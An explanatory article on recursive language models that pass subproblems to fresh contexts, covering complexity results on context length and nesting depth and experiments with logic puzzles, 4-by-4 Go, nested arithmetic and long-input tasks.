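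Calls and returns nest like brackets, and the nesting depth is the number of contexts on the stack. The software matches each return to its call, so the model doesn't have to determine which subproblem to resume.

Yang and colleagues measure memory as global space, the total length of all the contexts in the stack, and local space, the length of the longest one. If the three contexts at step 3 had 300, 320 and 340 tokens, the global space would be 960 and the local space 340. Local space is usually the tighter limit, because the model reads only the active context and ordinary storage can hold the others.

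### Exponential time in a small context

When no context may be longer than S, how much a model can solve depends on how deeply its calls may nest. In the table, S is at least the length of the input, and the limits leave out constant factors.

| Calls | Problems that some model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | all that take time S, but none that take much more than S² |
| Up to a fixed nesting depth | those that need memory S |
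| Any nesting depth | those that take time exponential in S |

The second row is also the best that any single-context method can achieve, including summarizing, in which the model repeatedly replaces its earlier text with a shorter version. A fixed number of levels therefore adds nothing to what ideal summaries could do. Unlimited levels probably add something, since complexity theorists widely believe that the third row includes problems that the second does not.

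The proof for unlimited levels works backwards through a computation. To find a machine's state after step t, the model makes calls to find the machine's state and the symbol it was reading after step t − 1. Those calls make further calls for step t − 2, and so on back to the start. Each context needs only the input and a few numbers, such as the step and a position on the tape, which stay short even in very long computations.

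A computation of a million steps may therefore need a stack about a million contexts deep. Each question about one step leads to at least two about the step before, so the number of calls at least doubles with every step, and the total work can be far larger than the stack depth. Storing answers for reuse would avoid much of this repetition, but the basic model does not store them.

Like the theorems on written reasoning, these results show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. They also assume that every call returns the right answer. Yang and colleagues prove that, under the same limits on context and nesting depth, a more elaborate surrounding program with several models and tools cannot solve a larger class of problems, provided the tools themselves do not perform more powerful computations.

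### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

To test the method, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve puzzles like the one about Alice and Carol. These are satisfiability problems, in which the solver must decide whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition. The model was trained on worked solutions to easy and medium puzzles, which had up to 30 conditions. Hard puzzles had 31 to 50. The table shows accuracy as a percentage, and guessing would score 50.

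| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Qwen2.5-3B | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |

The recursive model did best, but it was also the only one trained specifically on these puzzles. The experiment did not include a model with the same training that wrote everything in one context, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from recursion.

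Yang and colleagues trained three identical small transformers to decide whether the player to move on a 4-by-4 Go board could force a win. A position is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one, so the search is recursive. The models trained on the same searches, each in a different format. The first wrote everything in a single context. The second used PENCIL, a summarizing method from 2025 that replaced each finished part of the search with its result. The third used call and return.

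| Measure | Single context | PENCIL | Call and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search correct, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct final answer, familiar lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct answer with valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The first two rows measure next-token predictions when all earlier steps are correct, so one mistake does not affect the text that follows. In the next two rows, the models had to continue from their own output.

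The recursive model's advantage was greatest on the longer searches, which used 316 contexts on average. If every context must be right and errors are independent, its score of 38.5 per cent implies that it got about 99.7 per cent of contexts right. Its searches also contained about 40 per cent more tokens in total than single-context searches, so the benefit came from dividing the text rather than shortening it.

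### Why hiding text can help

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a transformer that sees the whole text can, in theory, imitate a recursive model with only a constant number of extra layers. The transformer has to find the calls that have not yet returned, much as it would find unclosed brackets, and then use only the text of the innermost one.

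To test whether training finds this method, the researchers trained the same six-layer transformer in both formats on nested expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result. Both versions were almost perfect when the written-out calculations were no longer than those in training. When the calculations were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the recursive version scored 99.6 per cent and the single-context version 14.2 per cent. At more than five times the limit, the recursive version scored 76.4 per cent and the single-context version 9.7 per cent.

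To find out what the single-context models had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, the final answer always equalled a value that an inner call had returned. When this no longer held in testing, the single-context model copied that value 92.7 per cent of the time and got only 7.0 per cent of the answers right. The recursive model, which could not see the value, answered 87.3 per cent correctly.

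A recursive model that handles a subproblem correctly in training will also handle it correctly inside a larger problem, because it sees exactly the same text. The proof covers only subproblems that occurred in training. The recursive model also lost accuracy on the longest calculations, where some individual contexts were longer than any in training.

### When the model chooses the calls

The models in these experiments learned where to split a problem from correct examples. A general language model without such training has to decide for itself. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts the user's text in a variable in a Python session instead of the model's context. The model writes code that reads parts of the text, calls a language model on them and stores the results. These subcalls are ordinary model calls when there is only one level of them, but with two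 or more levels, a subcall gets its own Python session and can make further calls.

The next table gives results for two tasks with long inputs. The model has to classify nearly every entry in a list to answer a question in the first task, and compare nearly every pair of entries to answer one in the second. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its subcalls.

| Levels of subcalls | GPT-5, entries | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, entries | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
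|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| None, but with Python | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Deeper recursion helped GPT-5, particularly with pairs, but on average did not help Qwen3-Coder. Across all four tasks, which also included searching 1,000 documents and answering questions about code, GPT-5's average score rose from 67 with one level to 71 with three, while Qwen3-Coder's fell from 43 to 41. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to Qwen3-Coder's more frequent programming errors, which extra levels pass on to subcalls. But a second level raised Qwen3-Coder's score on the document search from 44.7 to 68.0.

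On the pairs task, GPT-5 scored 0.1 with a method that repeatedly summarized the text and 58.0 with one level of subcalls. The theorem about a fixed number of levels compares the best possible models, so this gap does not contradict it. A real summary may leave out an entry that the model needs later. The Python session also keeps the original text and stored results outside the context, which the basic recursive model does not do.

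Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the original tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One was to classify entries, and the other was to find a single fact hidden in a long text.

| Levels of subcalls | DeepSeek, fact | Kimi, fact | DeepSeek, entries | Kimi, entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| One | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Two | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

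The second level lowered three of the four scores and raised none. It also took much longer. DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds to find a fact by itself, 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two.

Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drop from 85 to 70 represents only three questions and Kimi's drop from 60 to 55 only one. DeepSeek's score of zero is misleading because the model found the answers but did not give them in the required format. Its apparent gain from one level of subcalls may therefore reflect better formatting. The lists of entries were at most 65,536 tokens long, compared with about 131,000 in the original test, so the models had less need to split them.

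The loss of time is clearer than the loss of accuracy, but it partly depends on how the system runs subcalls. Zhang and colleagues' software waits for each subcall to finish before starting the next, although independent subcalls could run at the same time. A model can also make too many subcalls. Qwen3-Coder made thousands for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues warned against this in its instructions.

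### What a stack cannot repair

A stack returns each answer to the right place, but the model can still choose the wrong subproblems. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of connected parts, with one level of subcalls. On the mathematics problems, it scored 26.0 per cent alone, 5.6 per cent when it could split them as it chose, and 32.0 per cent when it had hints on how to split them. The corresponding scores for computer science were 40.4, 11.0 and 46.0 per cent. The subcalls worked the same way with and without hints, so most of the improvement with hints probably came from how the model divided the problems.

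A subproblem can also return a wrong answer. Deleting its reasoning prevents mistakes in that reasoning from affecting later steps, except through the answer, but it also leaves the model with no reasoning to check if the answer is wrong. In a search like the one about Alice and Carol, a false "yes" ends the search immediately with the wrong result, while a false "no" matters only if no other branch contains a solution. In a chain of arithmetic calls, an error is more likely to make the final result wrong, since each result usually depends on the one before.

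The third problem is missing information. In the basic version of call and return, the new context contains only what the model writes in the call. A call such as "Alice joins, Carol joins" would be useless without the puzzle's rules, so Yang and colleagues copied the original puzzle into every context. They also kept each question next to its answer, because "no" alone would not show which choice had failed.

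One of Wang's examples may be a failure of this kind. With two levels of subcalls, DeepSeek had to find "special magic numbers" in a text. It answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, instead of the ones in the text. A subcall that received the question without the text could have produced this answer, but Wang did not trace where the error began.

Copying everything into every subcall would prevent such omissions, but the active context would always be at least as long as the original input. Any text included in a subcall can also reintroduce misleading patterns, like the returned value that the single-context model learned to copy.
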